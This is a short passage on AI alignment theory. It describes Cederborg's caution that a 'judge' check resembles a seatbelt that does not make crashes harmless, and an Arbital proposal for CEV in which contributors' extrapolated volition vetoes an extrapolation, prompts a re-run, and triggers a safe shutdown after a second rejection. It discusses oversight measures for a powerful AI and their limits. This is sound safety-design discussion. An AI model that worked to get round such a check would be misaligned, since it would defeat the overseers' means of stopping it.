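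Cederborg compares relying on a judge to thinking that a seatbelt makes crashes harmless, but doesn't reject the idea of having one. A judge should therefore supplement other checks, and the designer should decide beforehand what happens if it rejects a result. Arbital proposes one such plan for CEV, in which the judge is the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors. This judge would vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating all of humanity. If it voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The judge would then vote on the new result, and a second rejection would make the AI shut down safely.
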